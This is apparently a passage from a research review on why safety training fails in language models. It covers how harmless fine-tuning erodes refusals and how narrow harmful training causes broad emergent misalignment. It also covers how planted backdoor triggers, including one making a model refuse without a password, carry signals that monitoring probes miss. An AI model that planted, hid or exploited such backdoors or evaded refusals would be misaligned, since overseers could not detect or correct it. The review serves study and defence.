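Earlier researchers attributed the loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning to particular examples that change the weights in much the same way as harmful ones. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 harmless examples whose effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful data. This still raised the share of harmful answers to 53%, compared with 76% for a random selection in the same experiment. Examples that resemble harmful data in their effect on the weights therefore make the loss of refusals worse, but they aren't necessary for it.

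Fine-tuning can also weaken safety more when its data resembles the original safety training data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) tested this by giving Llama-2 base models safety training on different selections of data before fine-tuning them. Harmfulness after fine-tuning was up to 10.33 percentage points higher when the two datasets were similar than when they were not. The proposed explanation is that refusals learned from a narrow range of examples are easily overwritten by training on similar material.

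The training method had a much larger effect in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. They compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with LoRA, which restricts the changes to a few dimensions. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B, including its scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Training on Alpaca | Harmful answers | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
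| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

After training on 100 examples, Qwen2.5-7B lost less than five points on MMLU and Llama lost almost 14, so the paper's description of the loss of general ability as mild is fair for Qwen but not for Llama. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, Llama scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. LoRA training on 5,000 examples shows the erosion of refusals more clearly, because Llama lost many of its refusals while keeping most of its knowledge.

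### Does the refusal signal drift or stop being used?

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, found that harmless fine-tuning turned the refusal direction away from the original in all three models they tested: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They trained the models on reasoning problems and everyday dialogue, and recomputed the direction as training progressed. It turned most early in training, and it changed strongly in deeper layers.

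To test whether the drift matters, they added a penalty to the training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{\text{layers, tokens}} \left| \hat{r}^{\top}x_{\text{now}} - \hat{r}^{\top}x_{\text{start}} \right|$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $x_{\text{start}}$ and $x_{\text{now}}$ are a token's activations before and during training, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages changes to the activations along the original refusal direction. It worked best when the team applied it strongly at the start and then trained without it. The table gives the average share of harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, that the models did not refuse.

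| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with a strong early penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 33.5% |

The penalty also reduced the drift and did not lower accuracy on the reasoning task. This supports Du and colleagues' view that drift is one cause of erosion. Some erosion remained, which suggests that drift along this direction is not the only cause. Comparing the results with those from a penalty on a random direction would show how much of the benefit is specific to refusal.

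Measurements of the weights also show a gradual change. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks Qwen3-8B as it trains on 5,000 harmless examples. The model's weights moved steadily along directions associated with dangerous behaviour, while its safety score fell from about 5 to below 1. These changes are correlated, but other changes in the weights could have caused the lost refusals.

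Guo and colleagues propose instead that the refusal signal survives but a stronger signal to comply overrides it. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to activations from earlier layers to measure how strongly they support each word. After training on 100 harmless examples, support for refusing words still rose through the middle and late layers, but support for agreeable words rose earlier and ended higher.

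They then copied activations at the start of the answer from the model before harmless fine-tuning into the model after it. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing words. But the model does almost no computation between the final layer and the choice of the next word, so this copy would restore the preference almost regardless of where the damage occurred. The smaller effects of copying at earlier layers are more informative. They suggest that later processing in the fine-tuned model still pushed it towards compliance.

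The team also measured how sensitive the probability of a refusal was to small changes in the weights. In the last layer's MLP, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for correct answers to science questions. They see this as evidence that harmless training damages the last step of refusal. But the sensitivity tends to be small when a model is almost certain to refuse and larger when a refusal becomes less likely, so the increase may partly be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

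The ease of restoring refusals is better evidence that some of the safety training survives. Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers down to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Starting the answer with a refusing phrase also helped, but the size of the effect depended on the earlier safety training. Harmful answers fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in a Llama model trained with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in one trained with about 10,000.

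The original refusal direction can also remain useful after harmless fine-tuning. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), a Llama-2 chat model fine-tuned on medical data still refused plain harmful requests, but optimised suffixes bypassed its refusals 31% of the time. Writing the original direction back into the weights of one layer lowered this to 4%. Fine-tuning can move the signal to another layer, so the best layer to repair was not necessarily the one that originally carried the direction. Because the model had kept its ordinary refusals, this result is evidence about restoring resistance to jailbreaks and doesn't contradict the failed repairs after harmful supervised fine-tuning.

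Drift and override are compatible. Du and colleagues mostly used larger datasets and longer training than the logit-lens experiment, which used only 100 examples. The signal might first lose its influence on the answer and then drift as training continues, though the early drift in Du and colleagues' models suggests that both can also happen together.

### Safety training leaves refusals in different places

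How a model learned to refuse may also affect what fine-tuning has to change. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, started from base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and gave each one three kinds of safety training. One taught the model to imitate safe answers, another added written reasoning about whether a request was safe, and a third taught it to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones.

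In all three models, the refusal directions from imitation and preference training were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning training. Activation patching also showed differences in the components that most influenced refusal.

| Model | Imitation | Reasoning | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | One attention head, which works against refusal | One late MLP | Spread across several MLPs |
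| Gemma | Spread evenly across components | A few late MLPs | Spread evenly across components |
| Qwen | Mainly MLPs | Mainly MLPs, one of which works against refusal | Mainly MLPs |

The models also differed in how safe they were, so these differences don't reflect only where refusals are located. On one set of harmful requests and jailbreaks, Llama gave unsafe answers 34.3% of the time after imitation training, 6.7% after reasoning training and 1.2% after preference training. The ranking of components was also unstable in some model versions, especially Gemma after imitation or preference training, where the components had similar effects.

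Intervening on the components with the largest effects did not always work best. In Gemma after reasoning training, adding the refusal direction at layers 22 to 26, where harmful and harmless prompts differed most, lowered the success rate of jailbreaks by 18.8 percentage points. Adding it at the later layers with the largest patching effects lowered the rate by only 5.8 points.

Fine-tuning two models on the same data could therefore remove their refusals by changing different components, because their safety training had built refusals differently. Nguyen and colleagues compared the models before any fine-tuning of this kind. A direct test would fine-tune all nine on the same harmless data and check whether the components that matter most for refusal are also the ones that change.

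## Whether narrow training leads to one common form of misalignment

The training sets that cause emergent misalignment can have little in common. One includes the false claim that starting a new exercise routine disqualifies people from giving blood. Another includes advice to buy cryptocurrency, given to a parent who asks about a savings account for a child's education. A third includes advice to a first-time skydiver to skip most of the training, and a fourth contains only code with security holes. Models trained on any of these can behave maliciously on subjects the data didn't cover. Several teams have found signs that the different datasets move a model towards the same internal state. In August 2026, a team at the University of Chicago argued that this happens only with datasets that resemble each other.

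### One direction for several datasets

The main case for convergence comes from Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They fine-tuned models on different narrowly harmful datasets and found that all the models learned the same linear representation of general misalignment, which they could use to control the behaviour. This representation is a direction in the model's activations, calculated as the difference between a fine-tuned model's mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers.

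*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives figures from the team's 2025 preprint. Directions from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing the direction at every layer cut one model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it at a single layer cut them to 4%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment. This transfer is good evidence of a common cause, but all the models were LoRA fine-tunes of one checkpoint. The team also noted that an effective single direction doesn't rule out a more complex representation.

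Convergence on general misalignment also needs an explanation, because a model trained on bad medical advice could learn only to give bad medical advice. Soligo and colleagues showed that this narrow solution exists, but that a model learns it only when training adds a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from a reference. The general solution had a lower training loss than the narrow one, withstood perturbations better and had more influence on the model's predictions of pretraining text.

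These results suggest why the general solution is easier to learn. Suppose a model already has a direction for "this speaker is harmful", which it uses to predict villains' dialogue. A small shift along that direction would make bad medical advice much more likely. The narrow solution would need the same shift, plus something that cancels it whenever the question isn't about medicine.

Nadaf looked for such a direction in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the model on the same answer twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Since only the prompt changed, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf extracted four dimensions this way for each of four subjects, including code. The overlap between subjects averaged 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for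 random subspaces.

These dimensions also had a causal effect on misalignment. Removing them throughout a fine-tune on bad advice lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding them to the untouched model raised the share to as much as 45.4%. However, the model that trained without them never learned the narrow bad advice either, so it may have lost the ability to play a bad adviser. Removing the dimensions after training eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The model may have had other ways to express it by then, or the later intervention may just have been weaker.

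### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a common cause by comparing how strongly sparse autoencoder features activated before and after harmful fine-tuning, without choosing a direction in advance. They took the 1,000 features whose average activation over 44 test questions had risen most and steered the original GPT-4o with each one. They kept the features that caused the most misalignment with no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and checked that subtracting these features made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

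Of the ten features that remained, the strongest responds to speech by morally questionable characters, and the team called it the "toxic persona". Several others respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. The increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, whether their training data was advice or code.

The models still differed in which other features became active. Training on obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm, subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement, and insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violations of privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors. The models seem to share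 one feature, while others depend on the training data.

A larger comparison also found different kinds of misbehaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They excluded test questions on the subject of the training data and compared nearly all the fine-tuned models with harmless ones trained on the same prompts. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in how often they showed each behaviour. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the variation could be chance.

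Two follow-ups from OpenAI suggest that training does more than switch on a bad persona. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined features that became less active after training. The feature whose activity fell most is normally active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Many of the features that best restored good behaviour did little to make the original model malicious when subtracted. Losing the assistant persona may therefore be part of what the misaligned models share, even though the loss alone doesn't produce malice.

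In the other follow-up, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) point out that the features whose activity changes most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. They therefore chose features by estimating how much each one contributed to a misaligned answer compared with an aligned answer to the same prompt. This method found more features that could control misalignment. Steering with the top feature, called "provocative", raised misalignment by 53%. It was also the strongest feature for making a model inappropriately endorse a user's beliefs, which it raised by 40%. A feature can therefore control emergent misalignment without being specific to it.

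The toxic persona feature doesn't account for every malicious answer either. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on some human-written datasets, the model gave misaligned answers mixed with many incoherent ones, and the feature was not very active. The team believes this is a different phenomenon.

### Overlap in the weights

Models can share a direction in their activations even if training changed their weights in different ways. For example, one model in the preprint by Soligo's team had a rank-one LoRA correction, so each change the correction made to the residual stream lay along a single line. According to Nadaf, the cosine between that line and the misalignment direction was only 0.04. Later layers partly converted one into the other, and the cosine between their downstream effects reached 0.42 by layer 40.

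Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour*, compared the weights directly. They found relatively high cosine similarities between the weight changes from different harmful datasets, and overlap between the low-dimensional subspaces that contained most of those changes. They also blended pairs of fine-tuned models. If $W_0$ is the original weight matrix, and $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the changes from two datasets, a blend is

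$$W_t = W_0 + (1-t)\,\Delta_A + t\,\Delta_B, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The blended models remained coherent and broadly misaligned. This would be expected if the two datasets had taught the model the same thing, since every blend would then contain the full change. It could also happen if the datasets had taught it two separate things, each able to cause misalignment at half strength.

Two fine-tunes can also change the weights in similar ways because they share a starting point. LoRA begins with random numbers, and fine-tunes that begin with the same numbers tend to change the weights in overlapping subspaces whatever they learn. Nadaf used a control for a related problem when measuring how closely three models trained on bad advice had moved in the same direction in activation space. The three models scored 0.90, compared with 0.11 for models with random weight changes of the same form.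 Harmless fine-tunes would be a closer control, because real training data may push models in a common direction even when it teaches nothing harmful.

### Three attention heads in three models

Haseeb and Tahir asked whether the same components produce the common direction in each model. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B on the medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, and computed a misalignment direction for each model from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original, and scored each head by how far this moved the activation at layer 23 towards the misalignment direction.

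Of the 368 heads tested in each model, three ranked in the top five for all three models. Any two models shared three of the seven heads in their combined top fives, a Jaccard index of 0.43. Choosing five heads at random for each model would give an index of about 0.007. All the selected heads were in the six layers just before layer 23, but choosing at random within those layers would give only about 0.03.

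To test whether the heads affect behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir took each model's top five and, while that model wrote its answers, replaced their outputs with those of the original model. They repeated this with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Share of misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads reverted | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
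| Random heads reverted, average | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The effect is large for the financial and sports models but smaller for the medical model, where the selected heads lowered the rate by only 10.6 percentage points more than random heads did (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 20.2). The heads are only part of the mechanism. Copying all five into the original model at once reproduced about half of the shift towards the misalignment direction for the financial and sports models, and about a fifth for the medical one.

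The transplant test used the three shared heads. For each prompt, Haseeb and Tahir took one aligned and one misaligned answer and measured how strongly a model preferred the misaligned one. This preference, $S$, is the difference between the average log-probabilities per token of the two answers. They measured it with the model's own heads, with the original model's heads, and with heads from another misaligned model, then calculated the share of the effect that the transplant recovered:

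$$\text{recovery} = \frac{S_{\text{transplanted}} - S_{\text{original}}}{S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{original}}}$$

In the financial model, for example, $S$ averaged 0.013 with its own heads and −0.107 with the original model's. Heads from the medical model raised $S$ to −0.037, which recovered a little over half of the difference. The table shows the average recovery for each combination.

| Heads taken from | Into medical | Into financial | Into sports |
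|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | – | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Financial | 1.10 | – | 1.04 |
| Sports | 1.19 | 0.98 | – |

A value of 1 means the transplanted heads worked as well as the model's own. The averages suggest the heads are largely interchangeable, but recovery for individual prompts ranged from 0.02 to 2.73. Haseeb and Tahir didn't transplant heads from their model trained on good medical advice, so their results don't show how much of the recovery depends on harmful training.

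Both the reversion and transplant results come from nine prompts, which produced misalignment unusually often. On a wider set of 168 prompts, the same three models gave misaligned answers only 27% to 35% of the time. All the aligned and misaligned answers used for comparison came from the medical model. The experiment is therefore promising evidence of shared components, but only for three advice datasets and one small model.

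### When the training data change format

The Chicago team first objects to the choice of datasets. The medical, financial and sports data all consist of users asking for advice and an assistant giving it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, added insecure code and a dataset in which the assistant merely expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some datasets in another format while keeping the content, for example by turning medical advice into functions that return the wrong answer about blood donation.

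They then extracted misalignment directions from fully fine-tuned versions of Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B.

| Base model | Datasets compared | Average cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
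| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The Qwen experiments vary content and format separately. Medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with a dataset on a different subject in a similar format, but only 0.46 with the same medical content rewritten as code. Format therefore seems to affect similarity more than subject does, though sharing content still produced a clear resemblance.

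Li and colleagues also tested the directions causally. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction at layer 32 lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%, so the intervention clearly failed to transfer. The increase is harder to explain, because removing a nearly perpendicular direction should have left the medical direction almost untouched. The insecure-code direction might carry something that helps keep the medical model's answers safe, or removing it might have disrupted the model more generally. The team did not report a test with random directions, which would help decide between these explanations.

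The rewritten datasets caused less misalignment than the originals, by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues infer that advice is a more effective format than code because it is closer to the test questions. But misalignment also fell when they turned insecure code into advice, and it should have risen if advice were more effective. Perhaps rewriting makes the data less effective at causing misalignment, whatever the new format. In one example, the assistant originally inserts a security flaw into code without comment, but in the advice version it openly argues that the same shortcut is fine.

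*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also tested the role of format, by varying the subject of the training data and the type of task separately. Misalignment carried over almost evenly from one subject to another but dropped sharply when the task changed. For instance, when models acted as tutors, those trained on bad tutoring misbehaved more in every subject than those trained on bad critiques. Retraining on good data, however, corrected misalignment well across tasks. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that a few steps of training on correct health advice nearly eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o.

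### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues offer an alternative to the common direction. They propose that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, which is strongest on prompts that the model already represents as similar to the training data. To test this, they took the activation $x(p)$ of each test prompt $p$ in the model before fine-tuning and compared it with the average activation over the training prompts, $\mu_{\text{train}}$:

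$$d(p) = 1 - \cos\big(x(p), \mu_{\text{train}}\big)$$

The test set contained 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Another language model rated how evil the fine-tuned models' answers were, from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance from the training data, put them into groups of up to 20, and compared the groups' average distances and ratings. The mean rank correlation across 12 combinations of model and dataset was −0.73, so prompts further from the training data tended to get less evil answers. The correlation was −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

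Averaging over groups removes much of the variation between individual prompts, so −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts a single answer. The team also reported the result from the best layer for each model, although the pattern held across many layers. For the three advice datasets, but not for insecure code, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, which might explain part of the correlation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support, because a model's activations before fine-tuning predicted how aligned its answers to different prompts would be afterwards.

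Distance was a poor predictor when the team appended random tokens to the original eight test questions. The added tokens changed how evil the answers were, but the correlation with distance was only −0.06 to −0.12 in three models. A direction computed by Soligo's method had a correlation of 0.69 in one model but −0.06 in another. The best predictor was a direction that the team fitted to each model's own evil ratings, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

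The distance result is compatible with a common direction. If every harmful dataset strengthened the same direction, but fine-tuning activated it most on prompts that resemble the training data, misalignment would still fall with distance from that data. The evidence against a common direction therefore comes from the cosines and the failed transfer. The distance measure mainly shows that misalignment is stronger on some prompts than on others.

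Li and colleagues also use distance to argue against the persona explanation. They reason that if fine-tuning gave a model a generally evil persona, the model should behave like one that has been told to be evil. They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models, which were either told to be evil in a system prompt or given eight examples of evil answers in the prompt. The table shows the correlation between distance and evil ratings on 2,000 unfiltered prompts.

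| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Evil system prompt | Eight evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | 0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | 0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Average | −0.745 | −0.082 | 0.429 |

Only the fine-tuned models became consistently less evil as distance increased. With the system prompt, the correlation between distance and evil was strongly positive in Gemma, but in Olmo it was as negative as after fine-tuning. The decline in the fine-tuned models is good evidence against a complete switch to an evil character that behaves the same way everywhere.

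It is weaker evidence against the persona features that Wang and colleagues found, because those features can be active to different degrees on different prompts. Nadaf's experiments also suggest that personas set by a prompt and misalignment caused by fine-tuning share some internals. Nadaf found the relevant dimensions by comparing system prompts, and removing them during training prevented emergent misalignment.

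### What both sides can accept

Both sides' results support the view that fine-tuning a given base model on datasets of similar format produces similar misalignment directions. Li and colleagues' cosines of 0.77 and 0.80 are close to those in the preprint by Soligo's team. They also come from full fine-tuning, which strengthens the case because the similarity can't be a by-product of LoRA. Neither side has shown that misalignment has one universal direction.

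It is still unclear whether convergence extends across formats. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o became more active after training on either bad advice or insecure code, while the directions in Olmo were nearly perpendicular. Both findings could be true, because a difference-in-means direction combines everything that distinguishes misaligned answers from aligned ones. If two directions of length one have a common component of length 0.4 and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine is 0.4 squared, or 0.16, which is close to the value for financial advice and insecure code. A sparse autoencoder could pick out the common component even though the directions differ overall. But a common component wouldn't explain why removing the insecure-code direction made the medical model worse.

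The training method may also matter. Nadaf describes experiments by Drake and Eberstadt in which LoRA training on insecure code activated a misalignment persona in a 32-billion-parameter model, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. Li and colleagues used only full fine-tuning, so the low cosines for insecure code in Olmo might depend on the combination of code and full fine-tuning rather than on code alone.

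Training on insecure code also causes little misalignment in some open-weight models, which makes the direction associated with it harder to measure. Nadaf's fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. Those trained on the same code presented as educational material did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. In GPT-4o, Betley and colleagues found instead that the insecure code caused more misalignment than the educational version.

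Even among advice datasets, convergence might partly reflect incidental similarities in the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after only a few good examples and then resist further harmful training, but the resistance disappeared once the good and bad answers were of similar length. Wang and colleagues likewise attribute the similar misalignment rates of their advice models to the way they generated the data. Datasets written by different people, with different lengths and styles, would test convergence better.

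All the direct comparisons of directions, weights and attention heads are between fine-tunes of the same base model. Two such models inherit the same representations of good and bad characters, and both can converge on these. The comparisons therefore can't show whether models pretrained separately would converge in the same way.

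## Whether backdoors reuse existing circuits or build their own

Unlike the other routes, a backdoor requires the model to recognise an arbitrary trigger and change its behaviour in response. The model detects the trigger, carries a signal through the network to the point where it chooses its next word, and then produces the planted behaviour.

Each stage of a backdoor could use existing parts of the model or new ones. Detecting the trigger probably requires something new, because ordinary text doesn't link a nonsense phrase to harmful answers. Producing the behaviour is the most likely to reuse existing parts, since a model that can already write French, for example, doesn't need to learn it again. The middle stage, which carries the signal from detection to production, could use either. If that signal resembles whatever normally precedes the behaviour, a monitor trained on normal cases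 could detect it before the model answers.

### Attention heads that serve a trigger and a language

The most detailed evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of mainly English and French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. Overlapping teams at Inria, a French research institute, have studied these triggers because a change of language is easy to measure and studying it doesn't require building a harmful model.

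*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* looks for attention heads that respond both to a trigger and to the language the trigger makes the model switch to. To find the trigger heads, it runs the model on English passages followed by either the real trigger or a fake Latin phrase of the same length. It then copies each head's average output from the real-trigger runs into the fake-trigger runs, one head at a time, and measures how much more likely the first token of a French or German continuation becomes. To find the language heads, it uses no trigger and copies outputs from runs on French or German passages into runs on English ones.

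Of the ten strongest heads of each kind, three to six were the same, depending on the model and language, which gives the Jaccard indices of 0.18 to 0.43 mentioned earlier. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the index was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German, compared with 0.33 to 0.67 between any two ordinary languages. A trigger therefore shares nearly as many heads with its language as two languages share with each other.

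This is good evidence of reuse, but mainly in the last stage of processing. Most of the trigger heads in the 8-billion-parameter model are in the last third of the layers, whereas the trigger's representation forms in the first 7.5% to 25%. The method also favours overlap near the output, because it scores heads by their effect on a French or German word. Any process that produces French is likely to involve some of the heads that promote French words.

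Removing the shared heads made all three models worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. The team suggests that extensive training on French gave these models other ways to produce it. If so, the French trigger can also use those alternatives and does not depend on the shared heads.

### A signal that language probes miss

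In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger's effect through the 8-billion-parameter model. They measured the model's preference for French as the average logit of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words. They then corrupted the trigger, copied in one component's output from a run with the trigger intact, and calculated what share of the lost preference this restored.

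Many attention heads in layers 3 to 7 detect the trigger together. No single head recovered more than about 3% of the preference for French, and the ten strongest together recovered 20% to 25%. The order of the trigger's three Latin words hardly matters. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a complete reversal, worked 70% of the time. But scrambling the tokens across word boundaries cut the share of prompts that led to a preference for French from 98% to 12%. The model seems to recognise each word separately and then combine the results.

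After layer 7, the signal is concentrated at the trigger's last token. The team replaced that token's activation with one from a run that used common English words instead of the trigger. Doing this at layer 5, 15 or 31 removed about 95% of the preference for French. A large effect is unavoidable at layer 31, the last layer, because the model predicts its next word from this token. The effects at layers 5 and 15 are more informative. Later attention could have read the trigger again from its other tokens, but evidently this didn't make up for the loss.

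Kulumba and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish French from English text. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer but classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26. The switch therefore depended on the signal at a depth where the probes couldn't detect it.

The last layer's MLP turns the signal into French words. Copying its output alone recovered about 63% of the preference for French, roughly three times as much as any other component. But that output already contains the result of all the earlier steps, so the 63% doesn't show where in the model the choice of French is determined.

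### How both findings can hold

The two studies describe different stages. Suppose that in the middle layers, ordinary French text sets a number $f$ to 1, and the trigger sets a separate number $t$ to 1. The last layers then add them:

$$\text{preference for French} = f + t$$

A probe trained on ordinary text detects $f$ and misses the trigger, but setting $t$ to zero still stops the switch. The component that adds $f$ and $t$ is used for both ordinary French and the trigger, so it belongs to both circuits. In this example, the model represents the trigger signal separately but uses shared components to produce the behaviour.

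The layer numbers roughly fit this account. Three heads that stood out for both the trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, just beyond the layers where the probes failed most clearly. However, Kulumba and colleagues found that individual components between layer 8 and the last layer contributed little, apart from an unstable effect of attention in layer 17. This implies that the shared heads also contribute little, which agrees with the weak effect of removing them for French.

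The second study's proposal that the hidden signal is perpendicular to the model's natural French direction needs more caution. Kulumba and colleagues computed the French direction by subtracting activations for English sentences from those for their French translations and averaging the differences over 30 pairs. These differences pointed in similar directions only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the trigger signal seemed most hidden, their directions varied so much that the average meant little. The researchers acknowledge that there was no stable French direction for the signal to be perpendicular to, and they rely on their causal experiments instead.

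The probe results don't depend on that average, but they may have a simpler explanation. A triggered prompt is still mostly English, and only its continuation is French. The probes' training sentences didn't separate the language of the text so far from the language of the next word, so the probes may have correctly classified the text so far as English. A useful control would be an English prompt that asks for a French translation. If the probes classified this as English too, the trigger's signal might be no more hidden than the signal for an ordinary change of language.

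### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, did use translation requests as a control. They trained sparse autoencoders on the two smaller Gaperon models and looked for features that were active at the end of a trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary pretraining text. They scored each feature with F1, which is 1 if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. Then they tested whether removing the highest-scoring features stopped the switch, and whether adding one caused it without the trigger.

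The table shows the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. Figures in the same row can come from different autoencoders.

| Source of the features | Best F1, both triggers | French without the trigger, feature added | Fall in triggered French, features removed | Fall in triggered German, features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 1 point |
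| MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points | 92 points |

A feature can therefore detect a trigger perfectly and have almost no influence on what the model does. Only the residual stream contained features that controlled the switch to French, as one would expect if the signal had already left the components that first detected it. Even there, the result depended on the autoencoder: a larger one trained at the same layer had a feature that detected the trigger equally well, but adding its features produced French on at most 4% of prompts.

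At the last layer, the features that best matched the French trigger mostly promoted common French words. Removing them didn't stop the model from switching to French, and adding them produced French on no more than 3% of prompts. They seem to reflect a switch that has already happened inside the model.

Some features detect both the French and German triggers. In the autoencoder that gave the strongest French result, the same feature was the best detector for both triggers, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. It apparently responds to the presence of a trigger without distinguishing between the languages. Across the layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, the sets of good detectors for French and German had an average Jaccard index of 0.37. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the two sets had no features in common.

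Another experiment suggests that the middle-layer signal differs from ordinary language features. At layer 15, autoencoders trained on text without triggers still contained features that could switch the model to French on 91% of prompts and to German on 93%. But when the researchers replaced the model's activations with these autoencoders' reconstructions, the triggers worked only 16% of the time for French and 0% for German. The reconstructions could express a choice of language but had lost most of the trigger signal. At layer 26, some autoencoders trained without triggers preserved the switch 75% of the time for French and 92% for German. The signal may therefore become more like ordinary language features by that depth, although the autoencoders also differed in other ways.

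### Five features for several backdoors

These results come from one family of models and one kind of harmless backdoor. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (June 2026) make the much broader proposal that many backdoors with different purposes rely on a shared mechanism. They searched Qwen3-8B for features common to three backdoors. The first makes the model answer harmful requests, the second makes it refuse to help unless the prompt contains a password, and the third makes it reply with the phrase "WE ARE WATCHING YOU".

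For each backdoor, they ran the original and the backdoored model on the same 100 triggered prompts. They converted the activations into sparse autoencoder features and calculated the average change in each feature $i$:

$$\Delta_i = \text{mean over prompts of } \big[z_i(\text{backdoored}) - z_i(\text{original})\big]$$

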